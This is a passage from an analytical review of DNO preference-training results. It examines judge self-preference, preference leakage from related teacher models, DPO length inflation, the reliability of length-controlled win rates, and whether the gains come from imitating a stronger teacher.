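The effect was weaker when the judge was a related model rather than the teacher itself. The average score was 8.9% when the judge came from the same series as the teacher, such as GPT-4-Turbo judging GPT-4o's student, and 2.8% when it was more distantly related, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

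The training method mattered even more. In another experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on human-written data, sampled two of its answers to each prompt, and had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between them. Training it on these choices with DPO produced an average leakage score of 5.2%, and only 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0. DNO has features of both experiments, because it uses the DPO loss but its pairs also contain the teacher's answers. It also repeats the training several times.

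A rough calculation indicates how much leakage could contribute to DNO's results. For two evenly matched students, a score of 18.4% means each wins 59.2% of comparisons when its own teacher judges, which multiplies its odds of winning by 1.45. A score of 2.7% multiplies the odds by only 1.06. DNO multiplied the LC odds against its teacher by 1.8 for Llama, by about 3 for Mistral and by 4.1 in the 600,000-prompt run.

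If leakage were as strong as in the fine-tuning experiment, it would account for almost two-thirds of Llama's gain, a third of Mistral's and a quarter of the gain in the largest run, measured on a logarithmic scale. If it were as weak as in the DPO experiment, it would account for less than a tenth of each. The true share could fall outside this range because neither experiment followed DNO's procedure, but leakage alone is unlikely to explain the largest gains.

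Much of the leakage seems to come from the style and formatting of the text. When Li and colleagues used another model to rewrite the students' answers in a neutral style while preserving their meaning, the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead cut it to 9.8%. The judges could barely recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small text classifier correctly identified which of the three students wrote each answer 82% of the time.

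### Bias or better answers

A judge may also prefer answers like its own because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where the researchers could check which answer was right. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders to reduce position bias.

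Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and that preference was usually justified. When exactly one of two mathematics answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, its answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The 97% is therefore limited evidence of good judgment, since a strong model that always chose its own answer would also score well by making fewer mistakes than its opponents. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier studies, which often failed to separate self-preference from answer quality.

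For DNO, the danger is greatest on questions that GPT-4 gets wrong. A student model that learned the same mistake from GPT-4's answers or ratings could win the comparison because of it. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges made fewer errors of this kind when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The AlpacaEval judge in the 2024 study gave its preference without writing any reasoning beforehand.

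Dubois and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges. The ranking of five models stayed the same, and neither judge put itself first, though both favoured themselves somewhat. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate 13 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo had given it, but raised the other models' win rates by only 4 to 10 points. A bias of this size could easily reorder the DNO ablations, though it may not reorder very different models.

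### Longer answers

DNO made answers longer in both studies. In the 2024 UltraFeedback run, answers to the training prompts averaged 162 words from the starting model, 671 after one round of training, and 361 after two. In the 2026 run, Mistral's answers on AlpacaEval grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. Llama's final average was 3,786 characters, but the median was 2,796, so a minority of very long answers raised the average.

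Mistral's answers may have grown longer early on partly because it was imitating its teacher, GPT-4o. Before training, its answers to the UltraFeedback prompts averaged 806 characters, while GPT-4o's averaged 1,148 and won most of the comparisons between the two. But after one iteration, Mistral's answers averaged 2,049 characters. Conciseness was also a criterion in the rating rubric, so neither imitation nor the rubric explains why Mistral's answers became so much longer than GPT-4o's.

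Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO can greatly exaggerate a small difference in length. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in one dataset, and 37.9 and 35.2 in another. Models trained on these pairs wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Park and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation, in which the model continues a weak trend in the training data to lengths the data never covered.

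The form of the loss may contribute to longer responses. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a small change to every token has a larger effect on a longer response. If training makes each token 1% more likely, the log-ratio rises by about 1 for a 100-token response and by about 6 for a 600-token one. When the preferred response is the longer one, many tiny changes can widen the gap between the two log-ratios and lower the loss. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO is sensitive to length, and its modified method shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

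Answers were also longer with a smaller β, which lets the model move further from its reference. Park and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and both DNO studies used values at the lower end of this range. DNO also updates its reference in every iteration, so answers can lengthen again each time.

People also tend to prefer longer answers, so length does not necessarily make an answer worse. But Park and colleagues showed that much of the extra length was unnecessary. They added a length penalty, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues later did in iterative DPO. At about the same average length, models trained with the penalty and a small β had win rates up to 20% higher than ordinary DPO models with β = 0.5.

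The evaluation settings may have made Mistral's answers even longer. After two iterations, the model averaged 2,951 characters on the training prompts and 5,365 on AlpacaEval. The prompts differed, and so did the sampling temperature, which was 0.7 in training and almost zero in evaluation. Low temperatures make a model more likely to repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. Tsai and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened with Mistral, so it is unclear how much of the extra text was useful detail.

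### Length control for very long answers

The length adjustment is least reliable when nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, as they are here. The regression then has few examples near equal length, and those may come from unusual prompts, so the estimate for the other prompts is an extrapolation.

Another difficulty is the shape of the regression's length term, tanh(Δ/s), which flattens out once the length difference Δ is large relative to its standard deviation s. Suppose the judge gives most of its length bonus to the first 1,000 extra characters. With a standard deviation of 500 characters, a difference of 1,000 gives tanh(2), or 0.96 of the maximum, so the regression can fit this bonus well. With a standard deviation of 5,000, the same difference gives tanh(0.2), or only 0.20, and the regression would assign most of the bonus to much larger differences.

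The penalty that guards against shortened answers can also favour models that write long ones. It keeps the length coefficient small unless the data strongly support a larger one, so when the regression can't separate length from quality, it attributes more of the result to the model itself. After three iterations, Mistral's LC win rate against GPT-4o was 18.44%, almost identical to its raw win rate of 18.53%, despite its very long answers. The length may not have helped it, or the regression may have failed to detect that it did.

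### Learning from a stronger teacher

DNO's gains might also come mainly from the teacher's answers, which a student could learn by ordinary fine-tuning. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, using a single round of DPO on several pre-trained models with prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

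Sharma and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 chose between GPT-3.5's answer and the model's own, and they trained the model on these choices with DPO. This did better than fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts, in many cases by more than ten points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every model. They conclude that AI feedback had mostly made up for a weak teacher. When they used GPT-4 as the teacher, adding its feedback brought no significant improvement.

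In the 2024 DNO study, further fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's answers improved the model by only about one point, which appears to contradict this, but the model seems to have learned little from those answers. Its answers on AlpacaEval averaged 1,420 characters, up from 1,174 before this fine-tuning, while GPT-4 Turbo's averaged 2,049. A model that had learned to imitate GPT-4 Turbo would probably have come closer to that length. This baseline therefore doesn't show how much a model could gain from the same answers with better training.

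The result from Sharma and colleagues has a different weakness, which is that their evaluation may have favoured fine-tuning. GPT-4 judged the models trained on GPT-4's answers, and when the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude as teacher, Claude was the judge. They matched the judge to the teacher so that the feedback and the evaluation would follow the same preferences. But in later experiments by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning on a judge's answers produced over four times as much leakage as DPO on the judge's choices. Sharma and colleagues also ran only one round of DPO, so they didn't test whether fresh samples from an improving student add anything.

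The 2026 ablation without gold responses is some evidence against pure imitation, since Llama still gained about five LC points without training on any of GPT-4o's answers. It could still have learned GPT-4o's preferences from the ratings. The fine-tuning control that Tsai and colleagues left out would help measure the value of the gold responses, but it would need a judge outside the GPT family. If GPT-4o were the judge, the fine-tuned model could win just because it had learned more of GPT-4o's style.
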